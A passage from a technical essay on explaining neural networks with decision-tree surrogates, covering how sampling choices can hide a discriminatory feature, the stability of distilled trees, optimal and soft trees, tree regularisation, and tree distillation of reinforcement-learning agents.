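This is lowest for the feature with the smallest pᵢ, so the tree splits on that feature first and then on the others in order of increasing pᵢ. The order reflects how common the favourable values are in the data. It gives no information about importance, because failing any one condition is enough for a rejection.

Whoever picks the data can therefore decide where the test on species appears. Suppose the model has four other conditions, which 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% of customers meet, and the bank picks a sample that is 70% elves. The tree then tests species fifth. If the regulator limits the tree to four levels, the tree leaves out species and approves everyone who meets the other four conditions. Its fidelity is 96.8%, and its only errors are on ogres who meet those conditions.

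A new-feature penalty would not move the test on species higher in the tree. All the features here are yes-or-no, so the penalty can't change their order. Below about k = 0.14 it has no effect on the tree, and above about k = 0.145 it ends the branch after the first test. The tree then rejects every customer but still has a fidelity of 92.5%, because the model approves so few.

A regulator can make hiding harder by choosing the sample. Wilhelm and Zweig show that if a share x of the sample are ogres and the model has m features, the bank can keep species in last place only if it approves at most (1 − x)ᵐ of the sample. With five features and 20% ogres, that limit is 33%. With 50% ogres it is 3%, so the bank would have to turn away nearly all its customers to hide the species test. The regulator can also include enough ogres that the tree tests species first. In the example above, 60% would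 be enough, because being an elf would then be the rarest favourable value.

An even simpler check for total exclusion is to run the model on a large random sample of customers and calculate the approval rate for each species. This check doesn't use a tree, so a rate of zero for ogres will be visible however the tree is arranged.

### Partial discrimination

Wilhelm and Zweig consider a second bank that discriminates less. It rejects everyone with a low salary, approves everyone with a high salary, and approves only elves among those with a medium salary. Half the customers are ogres, and both species have the same distribution of salaries. Wilhelm and Zweig prove that the tree doesn't need to start by splitting on species if no more than half the customers have a medium salary.

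At that limit, with a quarter of customers on low salaries and a quarter on high ones, the bank approves 75% of elves and 25% of ogres. Splitting first on high salary gives an average Gini index of 0.333, compared with 0.375 for splitting on species, so the tree tests salary first. The theorem covers only the first test. Here the second test is on species, and a reader would almost certainly notice it there.

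The test for species moves further down the tree as the discrimination affects fewer people. If 10% of customers have a medium salary and the rest are evenly divided between low and high salaries, the tree tests salary twice before it tests species. A tree with two levels would test only salary and have a fidelity of 95%, even though the network rejects every ogre with a medium salary and approves every elf with one.

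Approval rates by group are now harder to interpret. They are 55% for elves and 45% for ogres, but a bank with a neutral rule might have the same gap if ogres earned less on average, as disadvantaged groups often do. One has to compare elves and ogres with the same salary. Among those with medium salaries, the rates are 100% for elves and 0% for ogres.

For a tree, this means making species the first test and growing a separate subtree for each group. If the bank ignored species, the two subtrees would have the same rules, apart from differences due to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with six other participants, who could ask for explanations of how the bail model treated particular groups. Only one of the six trusted the model.

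Wilhelm and Zweig prove their results for simple rules with independent features and leave more complicated models to future work. But the main point, that a feature's depth in a tree depends on the data as well as on the model, holds without those assumptions.

### Do new queries give the same tree?

Suppose a user distils the same network twice with different random queries, and nobody is trying to hide anything. If the two trees name different features, at least some of the names reflect the queries rather than the network.

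Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how often this happens. The model they imitated was a random forest, and they made new inputs by adding small random changes to the training data. They grew 100 trees per dataset with a fixed number of queries, nine times the size of the training data. They then grew another 100 with a method that keeps adding queries at each node until a fresh sample would probably lead to the same split, up to a limit of 500,000. Two trees counted as the same only if every feature and threshold matched:

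| Dataset | Different trees, fixed queries | Different trees, added queries | Runs that gave the most common tree, added queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Car evaluation | 70 | 41 | 13 |

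With fixed queries, all 100 trees were different on five of the eight datasets. Both methods agreed with the forest about equally often, on roughly 80% of inputs or more, so fidelity doesn't indicate whether another set of queries would have produced a different explanation. Adding queries made the trees much more consistent, but on half of the datasets no tree appeared in even a third of the runs.

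The number of queries needed depends on how close the alternatives are. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, compare whole trees and not single splits. If the average losses of two trees differ by d, and the difference in loss on a single query has a standard deviation of σ, then another sample will pick the same tree with a probability of 95% once

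n > 2 · 1.645² · σ² / d².

If two trees give different outputs on 5% of inputs, σ² is about 0.05. Choosing reliably between them then takes about 2,700 queries if their fidelity differs by one percentage point, and about 270,000 if it differs by a tenth of a point.

Their procedure grows 100 candidate trees and groups those that use the same feature at every split, ignoring thresholds. It then adds queries until the best group would probably be chosen again, or until it reaches 100,000 queries. For a random forest trained on breast cancer data, the most common structure among trees of depth three appeared in 11 of 100 runs with 1,000 queries, and in 94 with the full procedure. The split-by-split method from 2018 reached only 14 on the same data. At depth seven, the new procedure no longer helped, because too many trees fitted about equally well.

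Even a tree that comes out the same every time may split on the wrong feature. The breast cancer data describe cell nuclei and include their radius, perimeter and area, which are almost the same measurement for a nearly circular nucleus. The stabilised trees nearly always start with the radius. This shows that the radius reliably fits the forest's outputs slightly better on the generated inputs, but the forest may use the perimeter just as much. Drawing every feature independently made trees of depth three more stable but, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it separates the candidates partly by combinations of values that rarely occur in practice.

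One of the 2018 trees shows how a sensitive feature can appear in a stable tree. It imitates a forest that predicts reoffending from data on 7,214 defendants. Of its 15 tests, 13 concern age or the number of prior offences. Race is tested once, at the lowest of four levels, and 918 people reach that test. A display with three levels would omit it. A new-feature penalty might omit it too, because the branch above it uses only prior offences and age.

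### Would the penalty make trees more stable?

A penalty on new features settles some near-ties but creates others, so it doesn't necessarily make trees more stable. If a familiar and a new feature have the same gain, CART picks each in half of the samples, while a penalised tree usually picks the familiar one. But if the new feature's gain is higher by exactly k, the penalty makes the two features tie.

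In an earlier example, a new feature A matched the network's output on 80% of inputs and a familiar feature B on 78%, so their scaled gains differed by about 0.05. With 100 queries, CART picks A in about two thirds of samples, and the tree with k = 0.1 picks B in about two thirds. The penalty changes which feature is preferred but doesn't make the choice more consistent. With 10,000 queries, each tree would pick its preferred feature almost every time.

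The penalty might also make the set of named features less stable. In the breast cancer experiment with 1,000 queries, the most common tree started with the radius, and one of the next most common started with the perimeter. Both used the same four features in a different order. A penalty wouldn't favor either measurement at the root, where every feature is new. After that, the tree could reuse its first measurement without penalty, while each new feature would incur the penalty k. One run might then name only the radius and another only the perimeter.

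The choice of k also adds variation, because Goldstein and Buja's rule can give quite different values on different samples of the same data, as it did for Boston Housing. But a penalised tree often has fewer tests, so there are fewer places where two runs can differ.

None of the studies discussed here has measured the net effect. Goldstein and Buja could have compared the structures of their bootstrap trees, but they report only the errors and the average k. An easy experiment for surrogate trees would be to distil the same network 100 times with fresh queries, with and without the penalty, and count how often each feature appears.

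### Keeping explanations the same after an update

A related problem arises when a model is retrained. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (Suzuki, 2026) addresses the concern that users may distrust an improved tree if its explanations suddenly change. It introduces CART-BCTX, an algorithm designed to grow a new tree with explanations close to those of the old one.

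In one version, when a split would add a feature to a branch, the algorithm gives the feature a one-unit bonus for each input whose explanation from the old tree included it and a one-unit penalty for each input whose explanation did not. Only inputs that the old tree predicted correctly count. If a node holds 100 such inputs and the old explanations of 80 of them used debt, debt gets a net bonus of 60 units. If 30 used income, income gets a net penalty of 40. A setting λ weights these units relative to the ordinary gain. As with the new-feature penalty, there is no penalty for splitting again on a feature that the branch has already used.

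Other versions measure how far the limits of each range move, for example from "debt above 40%" to "debt above 55%". Suzuki tested all the versions on ten datasets, with 100 random divisions of each. The old tree was trained on 500 examples, and the new tree on those plus 500 more. As λ rose, the explanations changed less, and the new tree's predictions improved less on the old tree's. The versions that compare ranges worked best and kept the sets of features more similar.

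In a spam-filter example, the measured change in the explanations was 4.17 with CART and 2.35 with CART-BCTX. The two new trees added and removed nearly the same number of features, so most of the improvement came from smaller changes in thresholds. Suzuki has not yet tested whether users benefit.

These trees were trained on true labels, not on a network's outputs. For a surrogate, keeping the old explanations makes sense if the network is the same and only the queries are new, but it could be misleading after the network has been retrained. For example, if the old network used debt and the new one uses the number of credit cards, a surrogate with a bonus for debt might keep including debt, and its users would not learn that the network had changed.

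### Changing one feature at a time

Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs can't settle which of two correlated features a network uses. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, a 2026 survey, warns that accurate surrogates of the same system can give completely conflicting accounts of which features matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examined open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that neither matching predictions nor matching internal mechanisms implied matching attributions, the credit given to each part of the input. It recommends checking a surrogate at the same level as the conclusions one wants to draw.

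For a claim about features, the direct check is to change one feature at a time, as in the search for the rare flag, and see whether the network and the tree respond in the same way. In the example with credit cards, the results for the applicants at that node would be:

| Change | Network's output changes | Tree's output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cards crosses four | 100% | 0% |
| Debt crosses 50% of income | 0% | 100% |

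The tree has 95% fidelity at this node, but its output never changes in the same way as the network's. The same test would show that the second bank's network uses species. Switching a random customer's species changes the network's output whenever the salary is medium, which is 10% of the time, but never changes the output of a tree based on salary alone.

The changed inputs can also be used to grow a better tree. Suppose half of the queries at the node are ordinary applicants, and the other half are copies in which either the debt or the number of cards has crossed its threshold. The test on debt agrees with the network on 95% of the first half but only 5% of the second. Its overall agreement is therefore 50% and its gain is zero, so the tree would not use it at any k below 1.

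Changed inputs, like TREPAN's generated inputs, may be unrealistic. For example, a cell nucleus can't double its radius and keep the same perimeter. It is better to start with real inputs on which the two features disagree, if there are any. In the credit card example, these are 5% of the applicants at the node, and fidelity on them alone is 0%. If the features never disagree on real inputs, the difference matters only to someone who wants to know how the network would behave in new circumstances.

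Changing one feature at a time can also miss a dependence. Suppose a network takes a majority vote of three measurements that always agree. Changing any one of them doesn't affect the output, so the network would seem to use none of them. Changing all three together shows that the network depends on the group, but the tree will probably name only one.

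## Do other trees, or networks trained to suit a tree, do better?

An algorithm that compares whole trees can match a network more closely than CART with a tree of the same depth. So can a "soft" tree, whose tests combine many features. One can also train the network so that a small tree can imitate it, or use a readable model in the network's place. They compare as follows:

| Approach | Fidelity | Readability | Cost |
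|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal tree | at least as high as CART's on the queries, for trees of equal size | like a CART tree, often with fewer leaves | seconds to hours of search |
| Soft tree | higher where the network adds up features | poor, because every test weighs every feature | training by gradient descent |
| Network trained to suit a tree | 81% to 93% in the main experiments | an ordinary tree, but not always a short one | retraining, which changes the network |
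| Readable model instead of the network | no longer needed | the explanation is exact | sometimes a loss of accuracy |

### Optimal trees

An optimal tree is the best tree of a given size by some stated measure. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, minimise

share of inputs misclassified + λ · number of leaves,

with a limit on depth. With the network's outputs as labels, the first term is the share of queries on which tree and network disagree. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it removes more than one percentage point of disagreement.

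Thibaut Vidal and Julien Ferry write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that existing methods for optimal trees "could be directly reused" in this way. Users could add constraints, for example that the predicted risk never falls as debt rises. Vidal and Ferry only suggest this and give no results for it. According to *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025), exact algorithms make trees more useful as global surrogates.

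Comparing whole trees is feasible because the two sides of a split don't affect each other. For example, if 98 irrelevant yes-or-no features are added to the network that flags a payment when exactly one of the card and the shop is foreign, there are about 980,000 ways to choose a first test and then one test on each side. But for each first test, the algorithm can pick the best test on each side separately, so it has to try only 100 × (99 + 99) = 19,800 combinations of a first test and a test on one side. It finds the tree that matches the network exactly, which CART would probably miss because the first split has no gain.

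Deeper trees take much longer to find. With k features and a depth of d, the search may have to solve on the order of (2k)ᵈ subproblems, or 320 billion for 100 features and a depth of five. Algorithms avoid much of this work by reusing stored results and abandoning splits that cannot lead to the best tree.

Babbar and colleagues save more time with an algorithm called SPLIT. It tries all combinations of splits near the root, assuming greedy growth below them, and then replaces the greedy parts with optimal ones. On bike rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for a fully optimal method. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks ahead one split at a time and usually took about a second. Looking one split ahead is enough to find the card and the shop, but it would not be enough if the output depended on whether an odd number of three features were "yes", because even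 after the right first test, no single split would improve a greedy search's tree.

### How much better than CART?

Babbar and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to 10 points on some datasets. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) examines this claim using 109 real datasets and concludes that it should apply only to trees with the same depth limit. Greedy trees without a limit can be just as accurate, but they are larger, so the main advantage of optimal trees is that they are compact.

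Van der Linden and colleagues found that adding data widened the differences between optimal trees and greedy ones, such as those CART builds. With a fixed depth limit, the greedy method failed to find the optimal tree however much data it had. So the plentiful data available in distillation may not help CART catch up.

More recent results come from Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti (2026), in *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders*. Their method, TREVIS, represents trees as points in a continuous space and moves through that space towards accurate trees with few leaves. They compared it with CART and several optimal or near-optimal methods on 18 datasets, with a maximum depth of five. The averages below are for versions that choose from a reduced set of thresholds:

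| Method | F1 score | Leaves | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.832 | 11.9 | 0.01 seconds |
| TREVIS | 0.841 | 8.9 | 8 minutes |
| GOSDT | 0.841 | 11.1 | 16 minutes |
| FLOW | 0.791 | 10.1 | 57 minutes |

FLOW and GOSDT both search for an optimal tree, but FLOW reached its one-hour limit on 17 of the 18 datasets. Such methods can do worse than CART when they run out of time.

TREVIS and GOSDT lead CART because of a single dataset, on German credit applicants. CART scored 0.580 there, about what it would get by always predicting the larger class, while the other two scored about 0.75. On the remaining 17 datasets, both averaged about a tenth of a point less than CART. Another method, DL8.5, had the highest average score, 0.851, but its trees averaged 19.4 leaves.

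These studies fitted trees to true labels and did not measure how much an optimal tree gains when it imitates a network. The gain might be larger in that case, because the network's outputs contain no noise, so a better fit to the queries should carry over to new inputs.

### Optimal trees with few features per branch

The usual objective penalises leaves rather than features. One could instead minimise disagreement plus λ times the average explanation size. The algorithm would then have to track which features each branch uses, as well as which inputs reach each node.

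Such a search would avoid the worst failures of the new-feature penalty. In the payment example, the exact tree uses two features on every branch, so its total loss is 2λ. A tree with no tests has a loss of 0.5 because it disagrees with the network on half of payments. The search therefore keeps the exact tree for any λ below 0.25, whereas a greedy tree with even a small penalty usually stops after one irrelevant test.

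Another option is to list many good trees and choose among them, which Babbar and colleagues do with an algorithm called RESPLIT. It produced 380 trees for the bike data, 370 of them within 0.01 of the best possible value of the objective, and 27 trees for data on reoffending. If the trees were fitted to a network's outputs, a user could pick the one with the shortest explanations and see how much fidelity that choice loses. The user could also check whether all the good trees use the same features.

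Trees with fewer leaves are probably easier to read. Babbar and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people rated such trees as easier to interpret. When trees had the same number of leaves, people preferred deep ones to shallow ones. This seems to conflict with the finding of Piltaver and colleagues that deep questions are harder, but a deep tree with few leaves has some very short branches, and many inputs may follow those.

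### Soft trees

Optimal trees still test one feature at a time, so they need many leaves to imitate a network that adds features together. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let each test combine all the features. A node with weights w and bias b sends an input x to the right with probability

p(x) = σ(β(x · w + b)),

where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and β controls how sharply it rises. The rest of the probability goes to the left. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its branch, and each leaf holds a fixed distribution over the classes. A single node of this kind can represent the rule "x₁ + x₂ is above 1", or the vote among 15 warning signs.

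A tree that assigns probabilities to its branches can predict from its most probable leaf or from the average of all its leaves, weighted by probability. Suppose a tree with one test sends an applicant left with probability 0.4, to a leaf that gives a 10% risk of default, and right with probability 0.6, to a leaf that gives 70%. The right leaf is more probable and predicts default. The weighted average is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 70% = 46%, which predicts repayment. Frosst and Hinton found averaging slightly more accurate, but it makes every prediction depend on every node in the tree. They therefore used the most probable leaf, so that one branch is enough to explain a prediction.

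They fix the size of the tree in advance and train all its nodes together by gradient descent, using a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions. Here are their results:

| Task | Soft tree, true labels only | Soft tree, distilled | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Letters, from numerical measurements | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |
| Outcome of Connect Four games | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |

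The 95.9% figure is for several networks combined. Frosst and Hinton report accuracy, not fidelity, but their accuracies imply that fidelity is between 96.0% and 97.6% for the digits. For the letters, fidelity is at most 85.1%, even with trees nine levels deep.

The loss in readability is large. The digit tree has eight levels, so one branch contains eight tests. Each test has a weight for each of the 784 pixels, which makes 6,272 weights for a single explanation. With images, one can at least display the weights as a picture, which would not be possible for a table of 784 financial measurements. One node separates 3s from 8s using the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect Four tree, the first test distinguishes games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre.

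Soft trees may also handle rare groups badly. Frosst and Hinton add a penalty for tests that send unequal shares of the inputs down each branch, because training tended to get stuck without it. At the root, the penalty is 0.69 times its strength setting for an even split and 1.97 times for a test that singles out 2% of inputs. They halve the strength at each level down the tree, so a test for a rare group is penalized less further down.

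*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses an L₁ penalty to recover some readability. The penalty grows with the absolute size of each weight, which pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. After training, the method turns each soft test into a yes-or-no test, then removes tests whose weights are all close to zero and branches whose conditions contradict one another. The individual tests become shorter, but a branch with five tests on two features each can still involve ten features.

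Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that their neural decision trees, a related kind of soft tree, fit better locally because deep networks have smooth, curved boundaries that single-feature tests cannot follow. The better fit therefore depends on testing several features together, which also makes soft trees hard to read.

### Training the network to suit a tree

The methods so far take the network as given. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, change the network instead. They reason that many different networks fit the same data about equally well, so training might find one that a small tree can imitate. Training minimises

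prediction error + λ · average path length,

where the path length is the number of tests a tree needs to reproduce the network's output. To compute the average, they run the current network on the training inputs, fit a CART tree to its outputs, and count the tests that each input passes through.

Gradient descent requires information about how a small change in each weight affects the penalty, which growing a tree does not provide. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights. They retrain it regularly because its estimates become unreliable as the weights change.

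They tested the method on recurrent networks, which process sequences, for 12 prediction tasks in intensive care, HIV treatment, speech and synthetic data. Agreement between network and tree ranged from 81.4% to 93.4% and averaged 88.8%. TREPAN's trees reached 86% to 96% agreement without any change to the networks, although those networks were smaller and the tasks were different.

The penalty improved the trade-off between accuracy and path length. On the intensive care and speech tasks, networks trained with it had an AUC 0.05 to 0.15 higher than networks with standard penalties on their weights, at the same path length, in the range of 20 to 30. (AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) But 20 to 30 tests per prediction is a lot to follow by hand.

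A sepsis specialist looked at some of the trees. The tree for mechanical ventilation used four measurements related to breathing, which the specialist considered sensible. The tree for death in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some with it. These predictions prompted hypotheses about missing variables. But this tree had the lowest fidelity of all 12, at 81.4%, so the strange predictions may have come from the tree rather than the network.

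Wu and colleagues say that training takes less than twice as long with their method. This is true for speech, where one pass through the data took 3,977 seconds instead of 2,117, but for intensive care it took 2,015 seconds instead of 822, almost two and a half times as long. Updating the second network only once every 25 passes makes the average increase small. The greater drawback is that the method requires retraining, so an outsider who can only query a network cannot use it, and the new network may make different decisions from the old one.

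Path length counts every test, including repeated tests of the same feature, so a branch that tests debt four times gets the same penalty as one that tests four different features. Wu and colleagues did not try growing the tree with a new-feature penalty or replacing path length with explanation size, though either change could leave the rest of the method unchanged.

### A separate tree for each region

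If the penalty uses a single average path length, training can simplify the network for some groups of inputs and leave it complicated for others. Wu and colleagues therefore developed a regional version, in which experts divide the inputs into regions, such as patients with mild, moderate and severe organ failure. Each region gets its own tree, and the penalty applies mainly to the regions with the longest average paths.

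In a synthetic example with five regions, it gave these results:

| Training | Accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| Penalty on one tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Regional penalty | 93.1% | 8.2 |

On six real datasets, the networks and their regional trees agreed on 87.6% to 91.0% of inputs. An intensive care physician found the regions helpful because they matched familiar categories of patients, and suggested dividing patients further by whether they were on a ventilator.

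Giving each region its own tree could protect groups that matter, but the penalty covers only the length of the explanations, so a region can have a short tree with low fidelity. Wu and colleagues report agreement for each dataset but not for each region.

Later papers use similar ideas. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024) describes a tree with non-linear tests, based on expert knowledge, that still performed much worse than the network it imitated. The paper adds a path-length penalty to the network's training to bring the two closer together. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025) uses a linear model as the surrogate, but any readable model that gradient descent can train would work. This includes a soft tree, which would remove the need for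 a second network to estimate the penalty during training.

### The remaining 10 to 15%

People discussing tree regularisation online have disagreed about how to interpret the network on the remaining inputs when it and the tree agree on 85% to 90% of them. One objection was that a failure may occur on one of the remaining inputs, where the tree does not apply. The person defending the method replied that the penalty is supposed to produce a network that is easier to inspect by other means, and that the tree only measures how simple the network is, so it need not serve as the explanation. They had no ready answer for someone who does rely on the tree.

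Wu and colleagues do not want the tree and the network to agree perfectly, because they hope the network will use its greater flexibility on difficult examples that a small tree gets wrong. Any advantage the network has in accuracy must come from examples where the two disagree, since they are right or wrong together wherever they agree. The tree therefore explains the network's predictions except on the examples that give a reason to prefer the network. Eshbaugh found a similar problem with linear surrogates that had high fidelity but lost the network's advantage in accuracy.

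The penalty may also fail to remove rare rules. In the main medical and speech experiments, every leaf had to contain at least 1,000 training examples. With that minimum, if only 200 examples had the rare flag from the earlier lending network, the flag could not get its own leaf. The rule would then add little or nothing to the path length, so the penalty would do almost nothing to remove it from the network.

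*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) raises a more general objection, that the method cannot explain how the network actually reaches its decisions.

### Using a readable model instead

If a tree is nearly as good as the network, people could use the tree instead. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use readable models rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. Her argument follows from the earlier objection that an explanation is either sometimes wrong or makes the network unnecessary. Because of the Rashomon effect, there may also be a readable model that is almost as accurate as the network.

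In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin applies this argument to trees. Breiman, a co-inventor of CART, had given trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin objects that the B was a grade for CART, which may fail to find an accurate tree even if one exists. Newer algorithms can find accurate trees with few leaves in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

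The results of Fidone and colleagues give this argument some support. On their 18 datasets, single trees from DL8.5 averaged an F1 score of 0.851, compared with 0.855 for an ensemble of boosted trees. They used the ensemble to select thresholds for the other methods, so an ensemble tuned for accuracy might have done better.

Vidal and Ferry agree that readable models are preferable where possible, but they point out that complex models often predict better. Single trees are rarely competitive on difficult tasks. In Frosst and Hinton's letter recognition experiment, for example, the distilled tree was almost 15 percentage points less accurate than the networks, even though its tests were hard to read. If errors cause serious harm, a better explanation may not justify losing that much accuracy.

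Rudin's argument also assumes that someone can choose the model, which an auditor or a rejected applicant usually can't do. If a bank has used a network for three years, replacing it with a tree will make future decisions easier to explain, but not past ones. The applicant wants to know why the network rejected the application, which the new tree might have approved.

If a tree can replace the network, distillation can help to build that tree. Frosst and Hinton intended their soft tree to make the decisions itself, and on all three of their tasks a tree trained with a network's help was 2 to 3 points more accurate than one trained only on the true labels. For this use, the tree's accuracy is what matters, and fidelity to the network is only a way to improve it. Goldstein and Buja's experiments are also more relevant to this use than to explaining a network, because they measured how well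 penalised trees predict true outcomes.

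## Can such trees explain language models and trained agents?

A decision tree can explain part of what a language model or a trained agent does if someone supplies meaningful features for it to test. Researchers have distilled game-playing and control agents into trees, and fitted trees to single units inside small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Trees distilled from agents often perform about as well as the original networks. But some have thousands of nodes, and good performance doesn't show that a tree depends on the same features as the network.

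### Features have to come from somewhere

*A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022) notes that ordinary trees need tabular data or hand-made features. A loan application is already a short list of meaningful quantities, but a text is a sequence of words, and a test such as "is the twelfth word 'not'?" means something different in every sentence. A test on a single pixel or internal activation is usually no more informative. Researchers therefore first extract features with a program or another model, then fit the tree to those features.

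The features limit how faithful the tree can be. Suppose a network sorts product reviews into positive and negative, and 100 reviews have identical extracted features. If the network calls 70 of them positive, any tree gives all 100 the same output and is wrong about at least 30. For extracted features φ(x), the highest possible fidelity is

E[ max_c P( f(x) = c | φ(x) ) ],

which is the average share of the network's most common output among inputs with the same features.

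The extractor's mistakes add to the tree's. If a tree would match the network on 95% of reviews given correct features, and the extractor's mistakes change the tree's output on another 4%, fidelity could fall to 91%. Fitting the tree to the extractor's actual labels may only hide the extractor's mistakes. If a feature called "complaint" really detects exclamation marks, and the network also responds to them, the tree can match the network perfectly with a rule that wrongly mentions complaints.

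*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) examines a transformer that scores essays. A random forest using observable features of the text reproduced the scores with an R² of 0.81 to 0.95 on held-out essays, and simpler summaries of the features did worse. The unexplained 5% to 19% of the variance could reflect unmeasured properties of the essays or a poor fit by the forest. A single readable tree would probably explain less of the variance than the forest did.

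The choice of features made a large difference for Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They distilled networks that steer five simulated drones towards targets on a grid, using CART trees with a maximum depth of 15:

| Features available to the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 14 raw observations | 78.2% |
| plus distances and other spatial features | 89.4% |
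| plus messages from other drones | 94.7% |
| plus progress on the task | 97.9% |

The networks also receive the messages, which are not in the raw observations, so a tree given only the raw observations could not have matched the networks fully. Even with better features, the trees were large. Each had about 1,800 tests and used 32 to 38 of the 50 features. Limiting the depth to 10 lowered fidelity to 91.2%.

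### VIPER

The drones' networks learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Distilling such an agent into a tree raises two problems that don't arise with loan applications. First, the tree's actions affect which states come next, so a small steering error can lead to states that the network never visited and the data doesn't cover. Second, some mistakes are much more serious than others.

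VIPER, an algorithm from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addresses both problems:

1. Let the network act for several episodes, and record each state with the network's action.
2. Give each state a weight according to how costly a wrong action would be there.
3. Resample the states in proportion to their weights and fit a CART tree.
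4. Let the tree act, label the states it reaches with the actions the network would have taken, and add them to the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the expected future reward if the network acts from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the agent first takes action a and the network then takes over. Suppose a car can expect a reward of 100. On an empty road the worst action lowers this to 99, and beside a cliff it lowers it to 0. The weights are 1 and 100, so one state beside the cliff counts as much as 100 on the road. This is a way to emphasise inputs that matter without listing them in advance, although it relies on the estimates of future reward being right.

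An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, also collects the states the tree reaches but doesn't weight them. On a version of the video game Pong, the two algorithms needed trees of these sizes:

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Bastani and colleagues also construct an example in which ranking two simple policies by fidelity puts the worse one first. The policy that differs from the best policy at a single step earns nothing, while the one that differs at almost every step it takes earns nearly the maximum.

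The trees were built so that a computer could check them for safety, which is a different aim from explaining the network. The Pong network received images, while the tree received quantities such as the ball's position and speed, so the tree can't show which parts of the image the network responds to. In a simpler version of Pong, a checking program found that a tree with 31 nodes could miss the ball when it started near the edge of the screen. The network didn't make this mistake, so the tree would have been misleading as an explanation of the network.

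Other tasks needed much smaller or larger trees. A single test was enough to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, but the tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes to earn 96% of the network's reward. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that approximates an agent poorly also performs poorly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together.

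### A tree that outperforms its network

Many recent studies judge distilled trees mainly by their task performance. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) monitored how often a tree of depth seven agreed with its network, but its main measure was whether the tree could maintain balance for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive trials. This is the right test for a tree that will replace the network, but a weak test of whether the tree explains it, as an experiment on power grids shows.

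Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated grid by changing how its parts connect. They recorded its actions only when at least one line was above 85% of its capacity, and fitted a tree with 100 leaves. Then they ran both on 100 new scenarios of up to three weeks:

| | Network | Tree |
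|---|---|---|
| Scenarios survived to the end | 37 | 59 |
| Average reward | 4,530 | 5,584 |
| Most important feature | load on line 11 | connection of element 8 |

The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and one of its top three in 99.9%. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples, so a rule that always took that leaf's action might also agree with the network fairly often. Dmitruka and Freivalds don't report how often it would.

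The researchers shuffled each feature's values and measured the effect to find which features mattered most. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected. The researchers suggest that operators may find rules about connections easier to check, which is a good reason to consider using the tree. But an operator who consulted the tree to learn why the network acted would get the wrong reason. The higher reward is also evidence that the tree behaves differently from the network in ways that matter.

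For the drones, Farooq and Iqbal tested whether conclusions about the trees also held for the networks. They proved that the network's probability of a bad event is at most the tree's probability plus the number of steps times the rate at which the two disagree. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, this adds 4.2 to a probability that can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here. They therefore ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes. The estimated chance of a collision was 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks. The chance of capturing every target differed more, at 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks.

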